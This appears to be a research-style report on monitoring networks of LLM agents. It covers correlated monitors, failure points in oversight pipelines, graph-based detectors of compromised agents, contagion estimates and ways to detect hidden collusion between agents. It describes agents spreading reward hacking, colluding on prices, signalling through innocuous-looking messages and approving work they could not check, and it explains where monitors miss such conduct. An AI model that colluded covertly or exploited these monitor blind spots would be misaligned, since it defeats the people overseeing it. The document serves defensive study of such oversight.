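Watching many agents at once should be a great advantage, because a sign too faint to use in one trajectory may become clear in the average of a hundred. Suppose a bad instruction reaches 100 researcher runs, and each then writes slightly less about whether the supplier is genuine. The drop is 0.3 standard deviations, or 0.3 times the typical variation between normal runs, which is too small to detect in a single run.

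If the runs vary independently, their random differences mostly cancel out, and the average of 100 runs varies only a tenth as much as a single run. The drop is then 3 standard deviations of the average, which is easy to notice. But if the runs tend to vary together, with a correlation of ρ between any two of them, the drop in the average of *n* runs is

0.3 × √(*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ))

standard deviations. With 100 runs and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about 0.9. The table shows how often a monitor would detect the drop if it allowed itself a false-positive rate of 1% and the variation followed a bell curve.

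| Runs pooled | Correlation | Drop in standard deviations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 0.3 | 2% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 8% |
| Unlimited | 0.1 | 0.95 | 8% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 removes nearly all the benefit of pooling, and adding more runs doesn't restore it. Copies of one model are especially likely to be correlated because they respond to the same events in the same way. If a supplier register goes offline for an afternoon, all 100 researchers may write less about suppliers, and the average will look the same as it does after a bad instruction.

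The firm can recover part of the loss with a comparison group. If another 100 copies work at the same time on purchases that the bad instruction hasn't reached, the offline register affects both groups equally, and subtracting one average from the other removes its effect. The drop is then about 2.2 standard deviations, and the monitor detects it nearly half the time. The firm has to know which runs belong in which group, and if the instruction reaches every run, there is no comparison group.

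Adding a second monitor helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful cases will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are independent. If the second misses half of the cases that the first one misses, together they miss 10%. Averaging five scores from one model reduces random variation but doesn't help catch a harm that the model consistently fails to recognise. In the million-action example, a second model with the first one's blind spots would dismiss fewer of its false alarms than an independent model would.

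Monitors from the same model family are likely to make the same mistakes as each other and as the agents they watch. If the payer accepted a false claim, a monitor that runs on the same model may accept it too. A monitor from another developer is a reasonable precaution, but models from different developers also often make the same mistakes. A second monitor helps only if it catches cases that the first one misses, as the rules did for Qwen3 but not for Gemma. The firm can count those cases in its own records.

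### Where monitoring can break

METR has described a basic monitor that checks each action before the agent carries it out and pauses the run if the action looks harmful, so that a person can decide. The Indian Express lists four ways in which METR found that such a system could fail. In the purchasing network they might look like this:

- The action falls outside the monitor's criteria. The instruction mentions forged invoices, but the planner picks a genuine supplier that charges twice the usual price.
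- The monitor never receives the action, as happened with the subagent calls in Anthropic's system.
- The monitor reads the action but doesn't recognise the harm.
- A person wrongly clears the alarm. The reviewer opens the payer's trajectory, reads that the supplier is approved, and closes the case.

Vague criteria are a common cause of the first failure. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that many organisations never specify what an agent may do, so their monitors check it against an unwritten idea of good behaviour. He suggests looking for a more specific warning sign, such as an agent that is denied access and then tries another way in. A firm can write that as a rule and have a program search the logs for it.

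Anthropic uses monitors during training, and it tested them on known cases of models gaming their tasks. According to Charnock and colleagues, the monitors reliably detected around 90% of these cases. The monitors would probably do worse on tricks that nobody has seen before.

Failures at each stage compound. If the criteria cover 90% of harmful actions, the monitor receives 90% of those, recognises 90% of what it receives, and the reviewers confirm 90% of the correct alarms, the firm stops only about 66% of harmful actions. A developer that reports only the monitor's own 90% catch rate would therefore overstate how many harmful actions are stopped.

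*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, finds gaps in what developers publish about their monitoring. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test attacks, but later filters can discard flagged cases, and it doesn't report how many reach a person. It has also acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the later stages, in which a model summarises cases and people review them, and that it sometimes changes its filters without checking how many harmful cases the new versions discard. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees had flagged independently, which is not very informative if employees notice only the obvious cases.

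GovAI wants developers to report the share of activity they monitor, the share of test attacks that reach a reviewer, the share that the reviewer escalates, and how long all this takes. The purchasing firm can collect the same figures with its weekly forged invoice if the reviewers don't know which invoice is forged. If the monitor flags a forgery on Monday but no reviewer opens the case until Thursday, the firm loses the money even though the monitor worked.

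## Can the pattern of messages reveal a compromised agent?

An AI monitor reads what agents write. Another kind of network-level monitor also uses who wrote to whom. It looks for agents that don't fit their surroundings in the interaction graph, a map with agents as points and the messages or delegations between them as lines. Such an agent may be compromised, meaning it follows an attacker's instructions or works from planted data.

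### From messages to a score

The first step is to turn each agent's text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers, but suppose for simplicity that each list has just one, which measures from 0 to 1 how certain an agent sounds that a supplier is approved. In the laptop purchase, the supplier's sales agent sounds very certain (0.9). The researcher writes only that the supplier claims to be approved (0.4). The planner and the payer both treat the approval as a fact (0.9).

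The second step combines each agent's numbers with those of its neighbours. A graph neural network is a program that learns from examples how to do this. A simple one uses this update rule:

h′ᵢ = f(A × hᵢ + B × mᵢ), with mᵢ = (1 ÷ |N(i)|) × Σ hⱼ

Here *i* is the agent to be scored, hᵢ is its current number or list of numbers, and h′ᵢ is the new one. N(i) is the set of agents that sent messages to *i*, and |N(i)| is how many there are. Σ adds up hⱼ for every agent *j* in that set, so mᵢ is the senders' average. The weights A and B determine how much hᵢ and mᵢ count, respectively. If each agent has a list of numbers, A and B are tables of weights. The fixed function f could, for example, replace negative results with 0.

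With A = 1 and B = −1, the rule gives:

| Agent | Own number | Senders' average | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 0.4 | 0.9 (sales agent) | 0 |
| Planner | 0.9 | 0.4 (researcher) | 0.5 |
| Payer | 0.9 | 0.9 (planner) | 0 |

The planner and the payer sounded equally certain, but only the planner sounded more certain than its source. Applying the rule a second time would also bring in the neighbours' neighbours. Every agent uses the same A and B, so a program trained on a small group can also run on a large one.

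The third step turns the new numbers into an abnormality score, and the fourth acts on that score by cutting the agent's links or asking someone to review them. The planner would also score 0.5 if it had looked up the supplier itself and found it on the list, so the score is a reason to check but not proof of compromise. Cutting off the planner would stop every purchase, so the firm would do better to hold this one order while a person compares the two messages.

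### Detectors with and without labelled attacks

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a detector of this kind for groups of language-model agents. It uses the numbers for both each message and each agent. After every round of conversation, it estimates the probability that each agent is compromised. It then deletes the outgoing links of the agents it flags, so other agents don't receive their messages in the next round.

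G-Safeguard is trained on examples in which the compromised agents are labelled. Wang and colleagues produced these by planting attackers in simulated groups, most of which answered quiz questions. In chains of GPT-4o-mini agents without the detector, the share of agents that misbehaved or answered wrongly rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds. With the detector, the share ended at 27.5%, so it prevented the spread but not the errors present from the start.

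The same detector also worked on layouts and models it hadn't been trained on. In star-shaped groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents, it reduced the final share from 74% to 29%. A version trained on groups of eight agents reduced it from 51% to 12% in a group of 65, and from 23% to 2% in a group of 80. But when attackers manipulated tools in groups of Claude 3.5 Haiku agents, more agents misbehaved with the detector than without it, in all four layouts.

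Few firms have a collection of labelled attacks on their own network, so *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector on normal conversations only. The software adds random noise to some agents' numbers, and the detector learns to keep the normal agents close together and the noisy ones apart. It combines each agent's own numbers with the average of its neighbours and the average of the whole group, then scores the agent by how little it resembles the others. The detector added only about 6% to the time the groups needed for three rounds.

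The next table shows the two detectors' AUCs for telling compromised agents from honest ones in attacks that poisoned some agents' memories. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Layout | G-Safeguard, trained on this attack | G-Safeguard, trained on another attack | BlindGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Tree | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Star | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Random | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

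Training on labelled examples made G-Safeguard very good at recognising familiar attacks but only slightly better than chance at recognising new ones. This comparison comes from the paper that introduced BlindGuard, so it isn't independent, but the result is plausible because a detector trained to recognise one attack won't necessarily recognise another.

BlindGuard is still not accurate enough for routine alarms. If the scores it gives honest and compromised agents followed bell curves of equal width, then at an AUC of 0.79, a threshold that flags 1% of honest agents would catch only about 12% of compromised ones.

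Miao and colleagues also measured how much the graph contributes by removing the trained network and comparing the numbers for each agent's text with those for the other agents' text. For planted instructions, the average AUC across the four layouts was 0.70 with this simple comparison and 0.79 with BlindGuard. For poisoned memories, the averages were 0.73 and 0.75. So most of the detection came from what the agents wrote, and the pattern of messages added a modest improvement. The purchasing firm could reasonably try the simple comparison first.

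### Planted attackers and false alarms

These detection results all come from planted attackers in simulated groups of at most 80 agents, which ran on models that now have successors. They show that the method can work, but not what detection rate the purchasing firm could expect in its own network.

The tests also made detection easier than it would be in a real network. In Miao and colleagues' main experiments, every group contained exactly three attackers, and the detector flagged the three agents with the highest scores. A real network usually contains no attackers. In the purchasing network, the same rule would flag three of the four agents in each of the 9,980 harmless purchases each month. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed score threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. The threshold worked about as well in chains, but in star-shaped groups with poisoned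 memories, 16% of agents misbehaved after three rounds, compared with 9% when the detector flagged the top three.

In groups with no attackers, neither detector changed the accuracy of the final answers by more than two percentage points. That is reassuring for a group in which every agent answers the same question, because the others can make up for an honest agent that loses its links. But the result doesn't show how many honest agents were cut off, which matters more in the purchasing network, where no other agent can do the payer's job.

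Agents that do different jobs are also harder to compare. The researcher writes about suppliers and the payer writes payment orders, so each looks unusual next to the other. The firm can avoid this by comparing a payer run with other payer runs. The method can still work when roles differ. Wang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard on groups with assigned roles and identified attackers with over 80% accuracy.

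Another gap is that evaluations of G-Safeguard and similar graph detectors focus on malicious agents, not on agents that rely on outdated information (*CatchBench*, 2026). If the approved list is a month old, the checker may approve a supplier that the firm has since removed, and its message would be exactly what a normal checker writes.

Newer detectors change the steps before or after scoring. *PropGuard* (2026) starts from agents that already look suspicious and follows their links, within and between rounds, to find others they may have influenced. It instructs the model doing the search to treat missing a compromised agent as worse than including a harmless one. That priority makes sense when the result is a list for an investigator, but much less sense when software automatically cuts the listed agents' links.

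G-Safeguard and BlindGuard act only after an attack has reached at least one agent. *SAIGuard* (2026) is meant to act earlier by simulating the state of the group's communication. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) flags agents whose activations, the numbers inside a model while it processes text, differ from a normal average. A firm that rents its models from a developer usually can't read their activations.

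### Will it spread?

A detector's scores suggest which agents are affected today. To decide how urgently to respond, the firm also needs to know whether their number is growing. Epidemiologists use the reproduction number, R, for this. In a network of agents, R is the average number of further agents to which each affected agent passes something on. If an affected agent contacts *c* unaffected agents and passes the thing on to each with probability *p*, then

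R = *c* × *p*.

If an affected agent contacts five others and has a 30% chance of affecting each one, R is 1.5. Each generation is 1.5 times as large as the one before, so one affected agent leads to about 58 new ones in the tenth generation, as long as enough unaffected agents remain. A safeguard that blocks half of the transmissions can stop the outbreak, because it lowers the chance to 15% and R to 0.75. The outbreak then reaches an average of four agents in total, including the first.

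Chance also matters, particularly at the start. With five independent contacts and an R of 1.5, about 32% of outbreaks die out on their own. A tester who plants one bad instruction and watches it disappear therefore hasn't shown that R is below 1.

Some agents also spread the infection far more than others. In the simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents infected by step 30 infected no others, while the most active 20% caused 62% of the further infections. About 20 steps remained after step 30, so most of these agents had time to infect others. An estimate of R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, will be too low if it includes agents infected very recently. The paper also calculates R separately for early and late infections, because R falls when few uninfected agents are left.

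To estimate R, the firm needs to log four things:

- Every contact, with the sender, the recipient and the time. This includes files that one agent writes and another reads, and contacts after which nothing happened.
- Whether each agent was affected before and after the contact, judged by the same test each time.
- The version of the text that the agent received, so that an investigator can follow it even after somebody rewords it.
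- Inputs from outside that reached several agents at once, such as a quotation that a supplier sent to everyone.

Suppose ten researcher runs have copied a planted line into their comparisons. The log shows that 50 unaffected runs read those comparisons and that 15 of them then adopted the line. The chance of transmission is 15 out of 50, or 30%, and R, the average number of new runs affected by each of the original ten, is 1.5. If the log left out the 35 contacts that didn't spread the line, the firm could still calculate R but not the chance of transmission, so it wouldn't know whether to reduce the number of contacts or make the agents more careful. If a run read two affected comparisons before it adopted the line, the log can't show which one it came from, but the firm could count half a transmission for each.

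Fifteen runs might also have adopted the line because they all received the same quotation. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) helps with this problem by using a statistical test of whether changes in agents' behaviour are related to what the peers they observe did earlier, after accounting for the trend in the whole population. In logs from six games, the test found this relationship in every game. Agents imitated their peers in five games and avoided their peers' choices in the sixth, which rewarded being different.

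### What experiments have measured

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) directly measured the chance of transmission for ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. In the main experiment, an affected agent exchanged messages with an unaffected one. Both then lost their conversation history and kept only their files. If the second agent was now affected, it met another unaffected agent, and the chain continued for up to ten steps.

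When an affected agent had the idea in its standing instructions, which it reads whenever it starts, 55% of its meetings led to a new infection, compared with 17% when the idea was only in another file. The number of infections grows if each affected agent infects more than one other on average (R > 1), which takes two meetings in the first case and six in the second. This suggests that a firm could reduce spread considerably by preventing agents from editing their own instructions.

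These rates are high partly because Papadopoulos and colleagues optimised the messages to spread. Even so, a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped the spread almost completely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune without a warning, but GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. In teams of six coding agents, harmful ideologies generally spread less well than benign ones. The same approach failed in a simulated social network, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found no evidence of very successful spread on Moltbook, a real social network for agents. They call the risk real but currently limited.

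Some ideas kept spreading just as well after their original content had faded. A monitor that searches for the original wording would therefore lose track of them, but a record of who passed what to whom would still show their spread.

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, found an influence that is even harder to see in the messages. They biased the first of six agents towards a particular animal and let the agents talk in a chain. Afterwards, all six named the animal more often than normal when asked for their favourite, though the effect weakened with each step. Fewer than 1% of the conversations mentioned the animal, and the researchers excluded those. The experiment used small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Conversations without the intended bias also changed the agents' preferences, so a monitor would need a comparison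 group. It's also unclear what R would mean here, because every agent is slightly affected and cases can't simply be counted.

In a larger experiment, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) tracked cheating on a programming problem in 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours. One planted agent per network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. R is therefore not a fixed property of a network or a model, so the firm would have to estimate it for each kind of behaviour it worries about.

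Agents also cheated when they had no cheater to copy. In a related experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that had seen no earlier attempts. An investigator who looked only for an agent that started the cheating would not find one.

The formula for R also assumes that each contact has the same chance of transmission, *p*, but *p* can rise with the number of peers who agree. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely an agent is to adopt a claim when different numbers of peers endorse it. Claims spread further in clustered networks, where an agent's neighbours are also each other's neighbours, than in random ones, which is typical of beliefs that need support from several peers. An initial R below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a claim will die out, because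 *p* may rise once a few agents in the same cluster agree.

### What the graph misses

Some influences on an agent don't pass through the recorded messages. The graph has no line between the two sales agents that follow the same market feed, or between agents that only share a notebook. The firm can fix part of this by adding files and feeds to the graph as points, with a line for every read and write. That won't help with a flaw that was in the model before the agent started. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that a backdoor hidden in a model's weights causes no unusual behaviour until its trigger appears.

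An agent may also believe something that it hasn't said. In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds. A single attacker left 45% of the others with the false answer, compared with 0.6% without an attacker. After every round, the researchers also asked each agent privately for its answer. A graph built only from the public discussion doesn't include those answers. The firm could do something similar by pausing a copy of the planner and asking it which suppliers are approved.

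Well-connected agents cause the opposite problem because they can look suspicious when they are doing their job. The planner writes to every other agent in the firm, so a detector that treats many links as abnormal would flag it constantly. Comparing the planner with its own past behaviour would work better. Well-connected agents still deserve attention because their mistakes reach more of the network. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that they help true information spread when they are reliable and false information spread when they are not. *Share-Borne AI Virus* suggests screening the output of the most widely read agents.

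A detector that compares agents with each other also fails when they all change together. If a bad instruction reaches every researcher run on the same day, they still resemble one another, so none stands out. The firm would have to compare them with last month's runs. According to the April survey, current software for deploying agents doesn't keep the necessary records of normal behaviour across sessions.

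*When Agents Go Rogue* updates its average of normal behaviour as it runs, so undetected compromised agents can contaminate the average. If each new round counts for 10% of the average, the average absorbs 65% of a lasting change within ten rounds, and the change soon looks normal. A frozen record of normal behaviour avoids this, but every agent sets off an alarm when the firm installs a new model. The firm could use a frozen record and make a new one after each planned update, using test purchases for which it knows the right result.

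Unrecorded links are probably the most common problem. If the firm records a random 80% of its links, it has only a 26% chance of recording every step of a message that travels across six links, as the one on Microsoft's platform did. The firm may be unable to record some links at all. Reid and colleagues warn that a compromise can enter from another organisation's agent along a path that the firm can't see.

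Gaps in the log also make an outbreak look smaller than it is. In the earlier example, ten affected runs passed the planted line to 15 others. If six of those 15 transmissions had been missing from the log, the firm would have calculated an R of 0.9 instead of 1.5 and concluded that the problem was going away.

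## Can hidden coordination between agents be detected?

An interaction graph can only include recorded contacts, and some agents coordinate without any recorded contact. Two sales agents might keep their prices high by watching each other's price lists, or by exchanging remarks about the market that look like small talk. To notice this, a monitor has to look at prices, timing, the agents' reasoning or their models' activations.

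### Three ways to reach the same price

Suppose two suppliers' sales agents both charge €900 for a laptop that would cost €800 if they competed. This could happen in several ways.

| Form | What the agents do | Evidence it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit collusion | They write to each other that neither will go below €900 | The messages, both agents' reasoning, and the high prices |
| Disguised communication | They exchange ordinary-looking remarks that contain an agreed signal | A reaction to the signal that an outsider wouldn't show, traces of the agreement in private instructions or notes, and the high prices |
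| Tacit coordination | Each watches the other's published price and stops undercutting it | The high prices, and the way each agent responds to the other's changes |

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) also considers collusion through shared incentives, such as a bonus that depends on two suppliers' combined profit. Reading the agents' messages does little to reveal this kind of collusion, because the agents have no reason to write anything unusual.

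Definitions of collusion differ in what they require. The definition in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues) requires only that agents jointly benefit at a victim's expense, without any secret agreement or intention, according to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026). Rose and colleagues do require communication, but they count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so sellers that watch each other's prices would still qualify. Reid and colleagues use "colluding" for a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying intent. That is practical for monitoring, since a monitor can observe prices but not intentions.

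### Comparing outcomes with a benchmark

An outcome screen ignores how the agents communicate and compares their results with those that competing agents would have produced. For prices, a simple measure is

price index = (observed price − competitive price) ÷ (monopoly price − competitive price),

where the monopoly price is what a supplier without rivals would charge. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means that the suppliers together charge as much as a monopolist. With a competitive price of €800 and a monopoly price of €1,000, a price of €900 gives 0.5. But if dearer memory chips had raised the competitive price to €880 and the monopoly price to €1,040, the same €900 would give only 0.125.

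The difficult part is therefore finding the right benchmark. *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments* (Hespanhol and Aswani, 2020) presents a statistical test of whether sellers are competing, for a regulator who doesn't know what the sellers are trying to maximise. Somebody who runs all the sellers can instead run them again without a private channel and use those prices as the benchmark. However, Anthropic's simulated sellers matched each other's prices from a public list even without a direct channel, so that benchmark could already be too high.

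*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that are supposed to cooperate. It gives them an explicit shared objective and measures regret, the gap between the best possible result and the one they achieved. If the best purchasing plan would save €10,000 and the agents' plan saves €7,000, the regret is €3,000. The audit analyses both messages and actions because they can suggest different behaviour.

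A simple screen can work well when the honest outcome is obvious. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that chose between an option the evidence supported and a worse one that a hidden subgroup wanted. A rule that flagged any committee in which somebody voted for the worse option detected successful collusion with an AUC of 0.990. In a second task, boards of agents reviewed software changes, and even honest boards sometimes approved bad code. The same rule caught only 15% of collusion in that task at a false-positive rate of 1%.

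The rule also has no data to use before the vote, so it can't prevent harm. In the committee task, 588 of the 1,000 attempts at collusion failed. An operator would want to know about those agents too, but an outcome screen can't detect an attempt that doesn't change the outcome.

### Measuring dependence between agents

A monitor can also check whether the agents' choices are related, without knowing what an honest result would look like. Mutual information measures how much one agent's choice reveals about another's:

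I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) × log₂[p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

Here p(x,y) is the share of weeks in which the first agent quotes x and the second quotes y, p(x) and p(y) are the shares for each agent separately, and Σ is the sum over all combinations that occur. The two sales agents from the coin proof each quote €800 (0) and €900 (1) equally often, so p(x) × p(y) is always 1/4.

| Pair of quotes | Share if independent | Contribution | Share if copying | Contribution |
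|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 × log₂ 1 = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 × log₂ 2 = 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total | | 0 bits | | 1 bit |

If the agents quote the same price in 80% of weeks, the mutual information is 0.28 bits. If they take turns being the cheaper supplier, it is 1 bit, even though they never quote the same price. Mutual information can therefore reveal suppliers rotating who wins the order, which a monitor that only counts matching prices would miss.

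Small samples make agents look more dependent on each other than they are. The ten weeks of independent quotes listed with the coin proof give 0.03 bits by this formula, although the true value is 0. The error grows with the number of possible prices, so a monitor needs to collect many weeks of data or group prices into a few broad categories.

*Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) uses mutual information between players' actions to detect varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and extends the method to poker. Rock-paper-scissors is a favourable case because the standard honest strategy is to choose at random, so honest players' moves should be unrelated. But sellers of the same laptop face the same costs and demand, so their prices will be related even if they are honest.

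*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) found dependence among agents that couldn't communicate. In the main experiments, ten agents each proposed a whole number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents didn't know the size of the group or each other's guesses, and were told only whether the sum was too high or too low. If all ten react to "too high" in the same way, the sum swings past the target, so they need to behave differently from one another.

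Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several agents' choices provide together but not separately. For example, if a light comes on exactly when two random choices differ, knowing one choice gives 0 bits about the light, but knowing both gives 1 bit. One of Riedl's tests takes the mutual information between the group's current error and its next error, then subtracts the information each agent's current guess gives about that next error. A positive remainder means the agents' separate guesses don't fully explain the group's behavior.

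Groups with plain instructions showed strong synergy over time but little coordination towards the target. When each agent had a persona and was told to think about what the others might do, the agents took on complementary roles. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) adds that performance improved only when a group's members were aligned but also differed from one another. None of these agents did anything wrong, but a monitor that treats dependence as a sign of collusion might have flagged them.

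### Copies that agree without any contact

The problem is worse with copies of one model, which tend to react alike without any contact.

Suppose both sales agents read a market feed that reports a shortage in half of all weeks. Each agent quotes €900 with 90% probability in a shortage and €800 with 90% probability in a normal week. Apart from the feed, they choose independently. They still agree in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of weeks, and the mutual information between their quotes is 0.32 bits.

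This would ruin the monitor from the coin proof, which flags any pair of agents that agrees in all ten weeks. Honest agents that share the feed agree in all ten weeks in about 14% of runs, rather than in one run in 1,024. If 20 of 10,000 runs were harmful, the monitor would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 67% to about 1.4%.

If the firm has a record of the feed, it can calculate the mutual information separately for shortage weeks and normal weeks. For honest agents it is now 0 bits in both. If the second agent copies the first, it is 0.47 bits in both. But the firm may not know everything the agents have in common, particularly what they learned in training, so it needs comparisons that don't depend on a complete list of what they share.

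| Comparison | Result if the agents only share inputs | Result if the second follows the first |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairing: pair the first agent with a copy of the second from a separate run on the same inputs | This pair agrees as often as the real pair | The real pair agrees more often |
| Delay: relate the second agent's quote to the first agent's earlier and later quotes | The relation is about equally strong both ways | The relation to earlier quotes is stronger |
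| Changed input: alter something that only the first agent receives | The second agent's quotes stay the same | They change |

Shuffled pairings have to keep the shared inputs the same. If the firm shuffled the quotes across all weeks, agreement would drop to 50%, and the honest agents' 82% agreement would look suspicious. The firm should shuffle only among weeks with the same report from the feed, or use separate runs. Riedl used two shuffles, one that mixed up the agents' identities and one that shifted their guesses in time relative to each other. The time shift preserves each agent's own pattern, so if the synergy disappears, it must have depended on how the agents' guesses lined up in time.

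Delays can mislead too. If two agents read the same feed but one reads it an hour later, the slower agent appears to follow the faster one. And if two agents exchange a message and then act at the same moment, their actions show no delay even though they coordinated.

Changing an input is the most convincing of these comparisons because the tester creates the difference and so knows its cause. It also requires the most access. The purchasing firm can rerun its own four agents with an altered message, but not its suppliers' sales agents. A marketplace that hosts both sales agents could rerun them this way.

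### What messages and reasoning reveal

Reading the messages works well if the agents write openly about what they are doing. Mohsin and Rahman tested a program that only counts words. It reached an AUC of 0.89 on published conversations in which agents colluded without being instructed to.

In other cases, agents write almost nothing about their coordination. Rose and colleagues had pairs of agents review each other's work while a software fault prevented the agents from sending enough of it to check. At least one agent approved the other's work anyway in 229 of 480 rounds. Another model read the agents' justifications and reflections and found open talk of collusion in only 2 of those 229 rounds. Rose and colleagues concede that the rest may have been poor judgement rather than deliberate collusion, in which case the agents had no agreement to write about.

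The committee task is a better test of what public messages can reveal, because the researchers knew which agents had instructions to collude. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. A classifier given every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a false-positive rate of 1%. One of Mohsin and Rahman's judge models caught 25%, perhaps from tone or hedging. The 5% figure is therefore a ceiling only for monitors that rely on the agents' positions, although Mohsin and Rahman treat it as a ceiling for monitors that read text.

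Judge models can look much better if testers score them too late. The two that Mohsin and Rahman tested had AUCs of 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. The difference arises largely because the full conversation includes the vote's result.

Whether a report of collusion is a false alarm depends on what the tester counts as honest. Denamganaï gave Claude Haiku 5.5 every seller's messages from 50 simulated markets, and it reported collusion in 44. These included nine of the ten markets in which the researcher had arranged no collusion. However, the sellers in those markets openly discussed minimum prices without being told to, so the model may have been right. It flagged only six of the ten markets in which two sellers used a hidden code without openly stating their intent, fewer than in any other condition, and it never named the pair.

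These monitors saw only the messages, whereas a firm that runs both agents has their whole trajectories. In Denamganaï's experiment, the partner mentioned the code in its own notes in all 40 sampled turns. In the committee task, a simple word-counting classifier caught 20% of attempts when given public messages and 49% when given the agents' instructions and private messages. A capable model would presumably do much better with the instructions and private messages, because they include the instruction to collude in plain language. So disguised messages are mainly a problem when the firm can't read the rest of the trajectory, or when the agents have learned to coordinate without writing about it.

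### When the messages look innocent

Two agents that share a secret can in theory send messages with exactly the same distribution as innocent agents' messages. A monitor that reads only those messages then does no better than chance at detecting the coordination, for the same reason that it couldn't tell from one agent's quotes alone whether that agent was copying another.

Imperfectly hidden messages leave traces, but agents colluding on prices need to hide very little information, because a single bit can signal whether to keep or lower a price.

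The limit applies only to the messages. A hidden signal does harm only if the other agent acts on it, so prices or other outcomes may still reveal the coordination. The agents must also have got their shared secret from somewhere, perhaps a common file, a private channel or somebody's instructions. Access logs might show that two agents with no joint task read the same document shortly before every price change. That wouldn't prove collusion, but it would give an investigator a reason to examine those agents and that document. If the agents learned the convention in training, though, the logs would contain no record of how they got it.

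Denamganaï's test checks whether an agent reacts to a hidden signal. Software takes the input that the suspected partner received, rewords the other agent's message without changing its meaning, and runs the model again to see whether the partner acts differently. It then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model with the same role and public history but without the partner's private instructions and notes. If the model tends to react to wording in general, both copies will do so. Subtracting the outsider's reaction from the partner's therefore corrects for this shared tendency, which is the main problem with comparing identical models.

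In a market with three sellers and three buyers, a code hidden in one seller's wording told another seller, its partner, whether to keep or lower its price. The table shows how much the partner's reactions differed from the outsider's, measured as total variation distance.

| Condition | Partner's reaction minus outsider's |
|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 |
| Shared bonus, no code | −0.01 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated plan | −0.10 |
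| Shared bonus and hidden code | 0.59 |

The result is promising but narrow. It comes from one model and ten markets per condition, and the seller that sent the code followed a script. The test missed the sellers with a shared bonus because they had no code to react to. Rewording would not remove a code that depended on what the agent chose to say rather than how it said it. A firm could still use the test in an audit, since it requires only logged inputs and permission to run the same model again.

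### Reading the activations of a whole group

A firm with access to the models themselves can look at their activations while the agents write. Rose and colleagues built NARCBench, a benchmark for this. Its core has 50 scenarios from 17 fields, such as medicine and finance, in which four agents vote between two options. In the collusion runs, two of the agents first agree over a private channel to push the worse option.

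The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that finds the direction in which the activations of colluding and honest agents differ most. Each agent's score is the position of its activations along that direction. The monitor isn't given the identities of the colluding agents, so it has to combine the scores into one number for the group.

Suppose a probe gives four agents scores of 2.1, 1.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A method called Peak Suspicion takes the highest score, 2.1. Deception Split subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, which gives 1.95 − 0.15 = 1.8. If an unusual topic raises every score by 1, Peak Suspicion rises to 3.1 while Deception Split stays at 1.8. Deception Split is therefore less sensitive to inputs that all the agents share, but it assumes that exactly two of them are colluding. Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents'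 activations are to each other, without using probe scores.

Rose and colleagues trained the probes on the committee scenarios, then tested them on other tasks. The table shows the best method for each task.

| Test | What the colluding agents do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Steer a committee vote in a field left out of training | AUC of 1.00 on all four models |
| Transfer | Six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review or manipulating a share price | 38% caught at a 1% false-positive rate (Llama 3.1 70B) |
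| Stego | Signal to each other in ordinary talk at a blackjack table | AUC of 0.99 to 1.00; 100% caught at a 1% false-positive rate (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Uninstructed | Approve each other's work without being able to check it | AUC of 0.73 (Qwen, 32B) |

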